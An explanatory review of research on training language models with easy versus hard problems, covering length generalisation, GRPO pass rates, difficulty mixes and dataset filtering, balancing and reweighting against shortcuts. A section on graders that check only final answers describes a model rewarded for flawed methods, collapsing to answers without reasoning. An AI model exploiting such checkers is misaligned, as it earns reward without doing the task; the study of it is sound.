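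The easy problems themselves helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell as problems got longer. Some decline is inevitable, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A ten-step problem is like two five-step problems in a row. After training in random order, the small model solved 90% of five-step problems, so if its steps had stayed equally reliable, it would have solved about 0.90², or 81%, of ten-step ones. It solved 60%, so its steps became less reliable in longer problems. The larger model solved 98% of five-step problems and 94% of ten-step ones, close to the 96% the same calculation predicts.

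The training method mattered more than the order. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on the longer problems if the model already had some ability. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes made models worse at the adding task and the knights-and-knaves puzzles. Mordig and colleagues attribute this to the models memorising the structure of the training problems.

Length generalisation is success on problems longer than those in training, and researchers have studied it extensively in arithmetic. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few long examples to the training set could enable models to solve long arithmetic problems, though this is no longer training on easy problems alone. The long examples may work as counterexamples to a shortcut. If every number in the training set has five digits, the rule "the last digit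 is in the fifth place" never fails, but a single longer number contradicts it.

Later work has looked for conditions under which a model doesn't need long examples in training. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that transformers generalise better on algorithmic problems when a single pass through the network can carry out the solution exactly. Lee and colleagues (2025) reported progress with self-improving transformers, which learn from their own output, but Kordi and colleagues point out that this work used rather simple tasks such as digit multiplication. Zhou and colleagues found that length can still be an obstacle in language tasks when commands are longer than those in training.

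### Hard problems that need a different procedure

A hard problem can also require a skill that the easy problems don't exercise. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generated problems for 44 easy, medium and hard tasks. The easy tasks include sorting and adding lists of numbers, the medium ones involve continuing number sequences, and the hard ones include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a balanced mix and on one that favoured hard tasks.

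| Training mix (easy : medium : hard) | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 61.6% | 30.3% | 16.4% |
| 33 : 33 : 33 | 89.2% | 68.4% | 28.6% |
| 26 : 18 : 56 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 31.2% |

Favouring hard tasks raised accuracy on them by 2.6 points but lowered it by about nine points on each of the other groups. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that skill at algorithmic reasoning doesn't transfer between difficulty levels.

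The experiment can't show whether training on easy problems alone produces skill on hard ones, because both mixes contained all three groups. The hard tasks are also different tasks rather than longer versions of the easy ones. Knowing how to sort a list is little help with Sudoku, which requires trying out possibilities and keeping track of constraints. If skill didn't carry over between these groups, the cause could be the difference in tasks rather than the difference in difficulty.

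The 2.6-point gain is also uncertain. It comes from one model, whose score on the hard tasks already had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over three evaluations before training. The reported results are also inconsistent. Srivastava and colleagues define the overall score as the average of the three scores, which is 62.1% after balanced training, but they report it as 57.4%.

### Drawing out a skill or learning a new one

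A possible explanation for these mixed findings is that easy data suffice when they draw out a skill the model gained in pretraining, but fail when the model still has to learn the procedure for hard problems. The jump in Llama-2-70b's GSM8K score after eight examples fits this explanation. So does an older result that Hase and colleagues cite, in which BERT, which had much less pretraining, did worse on commonsense questions when trained on easy data.

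In experiments by Mordig and colleagues, a small Llama model solved almost no problems with 16 or more quantities before training and about half of them afterwards. Before training, it could already solve 59% of problems with up to six quantities, and longer problems repeat the same operation of adding another number. So pretraining may only need to supply the individual steps, rather than the ability to solve hard problems, and training on short problems can make the model carry out those steps more reliably and for longer.

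A better version of the explanation is therefore that easy data can suffice when pretraining and the easy problems together cover every kind of step the hard problems need. This is consistent with most of the evidence, but no experiment here was designed to test it. It also risks being circular, because whenever easy training works, one can say that the model could already do the steps. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure what the model can do before training it on easy problems, for example by giving it several hundred attempts at each hard problem and testing each kind of step separately.

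The explanation would be wrong if training on easy problems taught a model a step that appeared in neither those problems nor its pretraining data. For instance, researchers could train a model from scratch on sums that never require carrying. If it then did well on sums that do, it would have learned to carry without seeing any examples.

It would also count against the explanation if a model could carry out every step and sometimes solved the hard problems, but training on hard problems made it more reliable and training on the same number of easy ones did not. Kordi and colleagues may have found this on MMLU-Pro, where training on harder groups of questions often helped with hard questions when training on the easiest group did not. But they did not measure which steps the model could already carry out, and avoiding the most convincing option in multiple-choice questions might produce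 the same pattern. A clearer test would use generated problems without answer options.

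## Which mix of difficulty works in reinforcement learning?

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model learns most from problems it solves only some of the time. Its attempts at such a problem earn different rewards, so training can make the successful ones more likely. If it always succeeds or always fails, every attempt earns the same reward, so training can't favour any of them. The best mix therefore depends on the model's pass rates, which change as it learns. A moderate pass rate can also be misleading, because lucky guesses earn rewards too.

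### What a group of attempts can teach

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The method then compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A_i is the attempt's advantage, which sets how much the update raises or lowers that attempt's probability. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

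Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent. The chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table gives this chance for groups of eight.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |

At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to get one mixed group. At 50%, almost every group is mixed.

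*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extremes of difficulty by training on 190 problems that a small model had solved in either all of 512 attempts or none. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for training with automatically checked answers.) The reward signal vanished, leaving only a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

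The formula also gives rare successes a large effect. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when four succeed. This helps if the rare success came from sound reasoning, but it also reinforces flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation.

### Why long puzzles alone can fail

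Ran-Milo and colleagues used the puzzle with two chains of arrows to prove that short problems can be essential. In their version, each chain has n letters. The model writes one letter at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns the reward if that is the chain it started on.

At each step, the model can move forward along an arrow, back against one, or across to the other chain. Always moving forward is the quickest solution, but other strategies get nearly as much reward. A model that usually moves back, sometimes forward and almost never across will also reach the right end eventually, though its path can be extremely long. The reward doesn't penalise the extra steps, so it isn't obvious that training will find the direct route.

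Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it does. Let c be the simplicity mass, the share of training puzzles that start within a fixed number of steps of the end, such as four. If c is above zero, then after a training time of order

n² / (c ε²)

every move is forward with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whichever letter the puzzle starts from. Under this bound, doubling the length of the chains quadruples the training time, and halving the share of short puzzles doubles it.

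The theorem also requires any remaining puzzles to start more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is probably a limitation of their proof, because models also learned from mixes that included intermediate puzzles.

Theorem 3 covers training sets with no short puzzles. If every puzzle starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain, such as a quarter, from the end, then training for any time below ε²e^(κn) changes the probability that the model writes any particular set of paths by less than ε. The constant κ is positive and doesn't depend on n, so the training time needed for a noticeable effect grows exponentially with chain length.

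A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that at each step the model has an 80% chance of moving forward and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts d steps from the end, its probability of giving the right answer is (1 + 0.8^d)/2. The last column of the table shows how much this probability increases if training raises the chance of moving forward to 81%.

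| Steps to the end | Pass rate | Mixed groups of eight | Gain from moving forward more often |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 57% | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 70% | 94% | 1.0 point |
| 15 | 52% | 99% | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 50% | 99% | 0.0006 points |

Mixed groups are necessary but not sufficient for learning from rewards. When the model starts 50 steps away, nearly every group is mixed, but almost all of the model's successes are luck, so the rewards contain almost no information about which moves were good.

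The proofs apply to a much simpler model than those used in practice. It has one layer of linear attention and never repeats the letter it has just written, and training changes only the part that determines which arrows it attends to. Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps. At the start, the model treats all letters alike, has a real chance of switching chains, and moves forward more often than back. This preference for moving forward represents some basic ability from pretraining.

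Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran experiments without most of these simplifications. They trained single-layer models from small random values, using sampled paths. With chains of 12 letters and starting points at every distance, the model solved 99.3% of the test puzzles and took the direct route in 94.2%. Another model, trained only on puzzles of up to four steps, solved every test puzzle of up to 11 steps by the direct route.

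Short puzzles alone were enough in that experiment, probably because the model couldn't stop before the end of a chain, so it couldn't just move once and answer. Very simple problems alone were not enough for a language model, perhaps because it can stop at any point.

### Equations instead of arrows

The experiments with language models used systems of equations with 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1. A typical equation sets a variable to the sum of two others, plus a constant, modulo 2. The equations come in scrambled order, and the model has to find the value of one variable. Complexity is the number of variables in the longest chain that leads to the answer.

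Ran-Milo and colleagues trained two models with GRPO for 800 updates and tested them on 1,000 problems of complexity 15.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Even mix up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Even mix up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing would get about 50% of these problems right, so the models trained only on complexity 15 learned almost nothing useful. Their training loss had levelled off, which suggests somewhat longer training wouldn't have helped. The models trained only on complexity 10 or below did far better.

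They also learned a sensible method. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the trained Qwen model on a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain, and used another language model to classify 100 of its correct solutions. In 98 of them, Qwen traced the chain back from the target variable and then calculated the values forward.

Another series of experiments used a small model with 100 million parameters. Its design, pretraining and task came from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025). According to Ran-Milo and colleagues, that work trained only on problems that were harder or easier than the test problems. They added a comparison with training at exactly the test's difficulty.

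The small model had learned from worked solutions with two to ten arithmetic operations. Ran-Milo's group then trained it with GRPO and tested it on 197 problems with 20 operations. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was correct.

| Operations in the GRPO problems | Solved, out of 197 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 only | 85 | 43.15% |
| Even mix of 10 to 20 | 167 | 84.77% |
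| Even mix of 10 to 17 | 155 | 78.68% |

The shortest problems here were at the upper limit of the model's pretraining, so they were easy only compared with the test problems. These percentages measure success in at least one of 128 attempts, so they can't be compared with the accuracy of a model that answers once.

A mix of complexities is also more varied than a single level, so Ran-Milo and colleagues tested whether variety explained the benefit. They compared training sets with the same number of levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on complexities 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on 13, 14 and 15. The small model solved 80.2% of the test problems after training on 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations, and 48.2% after training on 17, 18, 19 and 20. The benefit evidently came from including easier problems, which didn't have to be extremely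 easy.

### Hard for which model?

Some researchers recommend hard problems instead. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* estimated pass rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from five attempts at each problem. It then compared training on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the problems with training on a random tenth. Each run had 1,000 updates, with eight attempts at one problem per update. The table gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy on new GSM8K problems and the share of training groups that were mixed.

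| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (4%) | 26.7 (25%) | 34.2 (34%) | 29.5 (19%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (8%) | 24.3 (19%) | 39.4 (30%) | 34.9 (18%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (7%) | 28.5 (23%) | 37.3 (40%) | 36.2 (22%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (21%) | 39.4 (42%) | 40.3 (55%) | 39.4 (39%) |

The hardest problems produced the most mixed groups and the largest gains, but the random tenth was only one to five points behind. For the first three models, the random tenth beat the middle tenth despite producing slightly fewer mixed groups, perhaps because it covered a wider range of difficulty.

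Llama gained 36.5 points from training on the easiest problems. This gain is hard to attribute to better reasoning, because Llama could already solve most of those problems. It may have learned to write its answers in the form that the checking program expected.

A further experiment used 1,000 GSM8K problems, including 409 that Qwen3-4B had solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. Training on those 409 alone gave a test accuracy of 84%, compared with 77% for the full set. But both runs had 1,000 updates, so the full set provided only 409 updates on the problems that the model usually failed. Because this is a replacement design, the result shows that easy problems used up training time, but not that they taught the model anything harmful.

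*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reached nearly the opposite conclusion using competition problems from MATH. The researchers gave the untrained model eight attempts at each problem, then trained it on different groups of problems with an equal number of attempts. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
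|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| Full training set | 37.6% | 46.7% |
| Easy: solved in all eight attempts | 33.6% | 43.0% |
| Medium | 38.1% | 47.6% |
| Hard: solved in none of the eight | 31.9% | 35.5% |

Training on medium problems worked much better than training on hard ones, but it beat training on the full set by less than a point. One test has only 30 questions, and each correct answer on it adds 0.67 points to the average. With one fewer correct answer there, the smaller model would have scored lower after training on medium problems than after training on the full set. The paper also defines "medium" in two ways, one of which includes the easy problems. None of these mixes improved the average score of a third model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

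The disagreement over hard problems is partly about how many failed attempts make a problem hard. The table shows how likely a model is to fail every attempt at a problem it can sometimes solve.

| True pass rate | Fails all 5 | Fails all 8 | Fails all 64 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 33% | 17% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 94% |

A capable model that fails a school problem five times may still have a pass rate of 10% or 20% on it, and can soon learn to solve it. A competition problem that a small model fails eight times is more likely to be far beyond that model's ability.

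The experiments on MATH support this explanation. When the researchers called a problem hard after a single failed attempt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% after training on the hard problems. Requiring two, four and eight failures lowered the score to 39.2%, 37.7% and 35.5%. The smaller Qwen model showed a weaker trend in the same direction. Even with the loosest definition, hard problems did worse than the full set, so the number of attempts doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

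Hard problems also had less predictable effects. The same researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on a single problem per run, using ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. The model started at 64.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, and ended above that in all 20 runs with an easy or medium problem. In three of the runs with a hard problem, it never earned a reward. In the other seven, it learned to solve the training problem nearly every time, but its MATH-500 score ended anywhere between 48.0% and 71.4%.

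The researchers looked for changes inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. Training on hard problems brought out 35 reasoning-related features that didn't emerge with the other groups, compared with five unique to easy problems and four unique to medium ones. But hard problems also suppressed more existing reasoning features than the other groups did, and some of the features they strengthened responded to surface details such as the letters that label points in geometry.

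These counts could reflect writing style as much as ability, because a feature qualifies as related to reasoning if it responds strongly to words typical of reasoning.

### Making unsolved problems usable

If a model never solves a problem, researchers can sometimes rewrite the problem so that the model starts to earn rewards. One method is to reverse the question. "A shop packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each. How many pens is that?" becomes "A shop packs z boxes with 12 pens each, which makes 84 pens. What is z?"

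The study that trained models on MATH used this method on problems that the smaller Qwen model had failed eight times. The model averaged 36.9% on the five tests after training on the reversed versions, compared with 31.9% after training on the originals. Training on the reversed versions worked about as well as training on the full set.

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model clues to the answer. It starts with problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed in all 64 attempts and uses four versions of each. The easiest lists four possible answers, the next lists ten, the third shows part of the answer, such as "1__" for 101, and the last is the original problem. In every version, the model has to write out the answer, not just the letter of an option. Once half of its attempts at a problem are correct, training moves to the next version of that problem.

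The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on the original problems.

| | Qwen, unsolved problems | Qwen, average of five other tests | Llama, unsolved problems | Llama, average of five other tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 0% | 43.1% | 0% | 15.9% |
| GRPO on the originals | 6.4% | 39.4% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Rewritten problems | 10.1% | 47.1% | 8.6% | 19.6% |

Ordinary GRPO on unsolved problems lowered each model's average score on the other tests. Qwen still learned to solve some of the unsolved problems, so their true pass rates may have been low rather than zero. If 958 problems each had a pass rate of 0.1%, eight attempts at each would produce about eight successes. Chen and colleagues suspect that such rare successes made Qwen overfit to a few problems. They also suggest that Qwen models may improve even when the rewards contain little information.

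Repeated failure can also mean that the problem is faulty. Chen and colleagues initially found 8,922 problems with no correct answer in 64 attempts. They had GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, attempt each problem three times, and its majority answer matched the listed answer for only 958. Some of the others may have been too difficult for GPT-5.4, but in a separate check it classified about a third of the 8,922 as incomplete or unanswerable.

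Llama scored 32.2% on MATH-500 after training on the 958 checked problems and 24.2% after training on all 8,922, which suggests that removing faulty problems was worth the loss of data. Qwen's score hardly changed.

### Correcting the pass rate for guesses

Multiple-choice problems also reward lucky answers. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so about 90% of its groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. The differences in reward within these groups come from luck, so training on them doesn't teach the model how to reason.

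A simple correction separates solving from guessing. Suppose the model works out the answer in a share k of its attempts and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g. Its pass rate is p = k + (1 − k)g, which gives

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

If a model solves a share k of the problems and guesses at random on the rest, the 33.8% pass rate that Chen and colleagues measured with four options corresponds to a k of about 12%. On the equations with answers of 0 or 1, Qwen reached 52.9% after training only on complexity 15, which corresponds to a k of about 6%. With 1,000 test problems, the margin of error on that 6% includes zero.

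The versions with the easiest answers to guess were also the least useful for learning the original problems. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues used correct solutions to the rewritten problems for supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on the originals was 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten, and 18.9% with partly hidden answers. The model may have memorised some of the answers, since it was trained on rewritten versions of the same problems.

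Fine-tuning on a mix of two question formats worked better on new problems than using either format alone. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 15.7% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Its score fell to 14.8% after fine-tuning on questions with four options, but rose to 16.2% with partly hidden answers and to 18.4% with both formats. One possible reason is that each format contains counterexamples to shortcuts that work in the other. For example, a habit of choosing among options doesn't help when the model has to fill in a missing digit.

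Most of these results are consistent if the pass rate counts only answers that the model worked out rather than guessed. Training failed when that rate was close to zero, as with the longest equations and the competition problems that a model failed eight times. It worked when the model could solve some problems but still had something to learn from them. The hardest GSM8K problems were in this range for the models in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, since about a third of their groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, and a model is unlikely to guess a numerical answer correctly.

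This could also explain why an even mix of complexities worked without a curriculum. At first, the model gets most of its useful rewards from short problems. As it improves, those become too easy, but it starts to solve longer ones. A fixed selection of medium problems can't adapt this way. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* cites a method that keeps choosing moderately difficult problems during training and that reached its target 25% to 65% faster than ordinary GRPO.

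However, none of these studies selected problems by a pass rate corrected for guessing, so the explanation needs a direct test. Pass rates also don't show whether a problem gives practice, as the shorter equations did, in the steps that harder problems require.

### When the checker rewards a wrong method

A grader that checks only the final answer can reward a flawed method. A problem that a model solves with such a method is a shortcut example for that model, and reinforcement learning will make the model use the method more often.

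A wrong entry in the answer key can have this effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives the example of a man who takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the daily pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7 each, so he spends $41 a day and $574 in total. The question asks for the total, but the listed answer is 41, so a model gets the reward if it forgets to multiply by 14 and never gets it by reasoning correctly.

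Right answers reached by a wrong method matter most on hard problems. Suppose 1% of attempts at every problem get the right answer this way. If the model also solves a problem properly in 50% of its attempts, the wrong method accounts for about 2% of the rewards. If it solves the problem properly in only 0.1% of attempts, that share rises to 91%. GRPO also gives each of these rare correct answers a large advantage.

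In one such case, the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model repeatedly on a single geometry problem, for which it had earned a reward by writing the correct number with no reasoning. Over 58 updates, its average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, and from 30.7% to 21.9% on a set of olympiad problems. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 updates, before the decline in accuracy, so a sudden drop in length could serve as a warning.

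Training on one problem is an extreme case, because the model can succeed just by remembering the answer. In an ordinary training set, other problems would work against that habit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large a share of a training set can be problems with shortcuts before generalisation suffers. The theory-of-mind experiments with a shortcut-filled dataset didn't vary that share either.

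In the video game CoinRun, counterexamples in only 2% of the levels helped. A language model may need a larger share, because sound reasoning is much harder for a network to recognise than a coin.

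## How can a training set be built to favour reasoning over shortcuts?

The most direct way to discourage a shortcut is to remove the examples it solves. When nobody knows what the shortcut is, researchers can use a simple model to find examples that look too easy. But a simple model may also solve short problems that need the intended reasoning, so removing the examples it solves can remove useful ones too. Other methods add examples where the shortcut fails, or keep every example and change how much each one affects training.

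### Filtering out what a simple classifier predicts

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a filtering algorithm called AFLite and used it on a set of commonsense questions. A pretrained language model first learns from a small part of the data, then turns each remaining example into a list of numbers. AFLite repeatedly splits these examples at random, trains a linear classifier on one part and tests it on the other. An example's predictability score is the share of its tests that the classifier gets right, so an example classified correctly in 45 of 50 tests scores 0.9. AFLite then removes the highest-scoring examples above a threshold and repeats the process on the rest.

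In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 sentence pairs to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa on the filtered set and tested it on the HANS pairs where word-overlap shortcuts give the wrong answer.

| Training set | Any words from the first sentence | Unbroken run of words | Complete grammatical unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
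| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered set gave much better results than training on a random set of the same size. However, the right answer for all these test pairs is that the second sentence doesn't follow, so a model that simply answered "follows" less often would also improve. On two broader collections of tests, training on the filtered set gave about the same accuracy as training on the full one.

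A stricter filter left 92,000 training pairs. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and test pairs this way, RoBERTa's accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 92.6% on the original dataset. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and they acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples. This can happen because AFLite's classifiers, though simple, take their input from RoBERTa, which has already learned a lot about language. A high score can mean that an example contains a shortcut, or that RoBERTa can easily make the intended inference.

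Dataset cartography instead sorts examples by how a model's confidence changes during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, calculate two numbers for each example:

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability: σ = √((1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²)

Here E is the number of passes through the data, and p_e is the probability the model gives to the right answer after pass e. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the confidence is 0.55 and the variability is about 0.30. Examples with high variability are called ambiguous. Examples with low variability are called easy to learn if their confidence is high and hard to learn if their confidence is low.

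Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande and also tested it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar questions.

| Training questions | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard to learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous | 78.7% | 87.6% |

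Training on the most ambiguous third of the training set gave a score 1.6 points higher on the older questions than training on the full set. But when trained on only the most ambiguous 17% or less, the model did no better than chance, even though it could learn from random sets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy-to-learn questions made training work again.

This result resembles the earlier ones in which a model needed easy examples to start learning. It is weaker evidence, because large models often fail to train on small datasets, and an easy-to-learn question may contain a shortcut. The easy questions restored accuracy on WinoGrande, but on the older test the model did no better than one trained on a random set.

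A filter that favours difficult examples also selects mislabelled ones, because many hard-to-learn examples have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify errors from confidence alone, then checked samples from SNLI by hand. Of the examples the classifier flagged, 76% were mislabelled or ambiguous to a human reader, compared with 4% of the others.

### Balancing features against answers

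Balancing is meant to make a shortcut useless by changing how often its cue appears with each answer. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the answer in a language-understanding task. With two possible answers, this means p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i. Even "amazing" would have to appear equally often in positive and negative film reviews, because a competent reader knows that "hardly amazing" isn't praise.

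People who write or choose examples rarely meet this standard. Suppose someone starts with balanced reviews but rejects a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". That leaves 1 − r negative reviews with the word for every positive one, so 1/(2 − r) of the reviews with the word are positive. If r is 20%, that share is 55.6%.

Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, but it makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

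z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias and n is the number of examples with the word. With 100 reviews, a share of 55.6% gives a z of 1.1, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 reviews, z is 11. When they tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, they found far more biased words than earlier methods had.

Models pick up these weaker links too. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave an answer a probability 8 to 15 points higher when the word was strongly linked to that answer than when it was not. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so the effect could be different in full sentences.

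One remedy is to edit existing examples. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong assumptions, that these edits should change the right answer about half the time. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, edits typically changed the answer 43% of the time, and the edited questions had few words biased towards one answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals, probably because a word the editor leaves in place becomes linked to the opposite answer.

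Even when single words are balanced across answers, combinations of words can still act as shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a toy example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can memorise the word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

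If a training set were balanced so that no combination of features predicted the answer, a model would have nothing to learn from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but the two together determine it. A dataset in which no pair of inputs predicted the answer would therefore contain no information about the function. The same is true of text if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest document, is balanced.

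They also argue that some links are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and readers rely on such defaults when a text omits the details. This objection matters less for logic problems, where the given facts and rules are meant to be sufficient.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help, as it did when Zhang and colleagues balanced their logic problems by the number of rules. But a shortcut and the intended rule are both combinations of features that predict the answer. Their argument shows that statistics alone therefore can't separate the two, so someone has to decide which combinations count as reasoning.

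### Making the shortcut more common on purpose

If some shortcuts always survive, filtering may only make them harder to notice. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) therefore propose doing the opposite for evaluation, by removing apparent counterexamples to the shortcut from the training set and keeping only counterexamples in the test set. This shows whether a model can learn more than the shortcut.

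They identify counterexamples in three ways. One takes the examples that are hardest to learn according to dataset cartography. Another takes those hardest for a model that sees only part of the input. The third groups similar examples and takes those whose answer differs from the most common one in their group. Across four datasets, training on the remaining examples lowered accuracy on the counterexamples by an average of 10.1, 15.8 and 31.8 percentage points respectively.

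The effect was largest on QQP, the set of question pairs. With the grouping method, RoBERTa got 73.5% of the counterexamples right after training on the full set and 71.8% after training on a random subset. After training on the same number of shortcut examples, it got 31.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller training set therefore explains little of the drop.

Putting a few counterexamples back helped a great deal, but further gains required many more. Standard methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts gave little or no improvement. The classifications "biased" and "anti-biased" are only estimates. Swayamdipta and colleagues' results also suggest that a test made of hard-to-learn examples will contain many mislabelled ones. Reif and Schwartz recommend these splits for testing methods and don't suggest collecting biased data on purpose.

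### Changing how much each example counts

Reweighting keeps the shortcut examples but reduces their influence. A common version first trains a model that can use only the known shortcut. If that model assigns probability p to the right answer, the example gets a weight proportional to 1 − p. An example with p = 0.95 therefore gets a tenth of the weight of one with p = 0.5.

*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested reweighting and two related methods on six artificial datasets. Each contained a known shortcut, which the methods targeted, and a hidden one, which they did not. Reweighting made BERT stop relying on the known shortcut in all six. The table shows how it affected BERT's reliance on the hidden shortcut in five of them. Agreement is the share of BERT's answers that match the hidden shortcut, and 50% means the shortcut has no influence.

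| Task | Agreement with hidden shortcut, before → after | Accuracy without shortcuts, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compare two numbers | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare the sums of five numbers | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Check sums for divisibility by 7, 11 or 13 | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Combine "and" and "or" statements | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 72.7% → 100.0% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

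BERT switched to the hidden shortcut most completely on the two tasks it could not learn. When Ravichander and colleagues left the hidden shortcut out of the data, BERT still scored about 50% on those tasks. Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy at comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%. So removing a shortcut helps when the model can learn the intended rule from the remaining examples, but it doesn't make a difficult rule easier to learn. Adding easy examples might, but Ravichander and colleagues didn't test that.

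Ravichander and colleagues also tried removing the shortcut examples altogether. This worked worst when most examples contained the shortcut, because few were left to train on.

These methods need to know the shortcut, or at least have a model that relies on it. SART, which Cao, Liu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, tries to recognise shortcut examples from their gradients. It compares each training example s with a small validation set that doesn't reward the shortcut:

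A(s) = cos(g_s, g_V)

R(s) = (gradient size on answer tokens) / (gradient size on all output tokens)

S(s) = α·max(0, τ_A − A(s)) + β·max(0, R(s) − τ_R)

g_s is the gradient for the example and g_V is the gradient for the validation set. A(s) is low when learning from the example wouldn't help on the validation set. R(s) is high when most of the gradient comes from the final answer instead of the written reasoning. The example's weight is e^(−λS(s)). With the published settings of α = β = 1, τ_A = 0.3, τ_R = 0.5 and λ = 3, an example with A = 0.1 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.5 and a weight of about 0.22.

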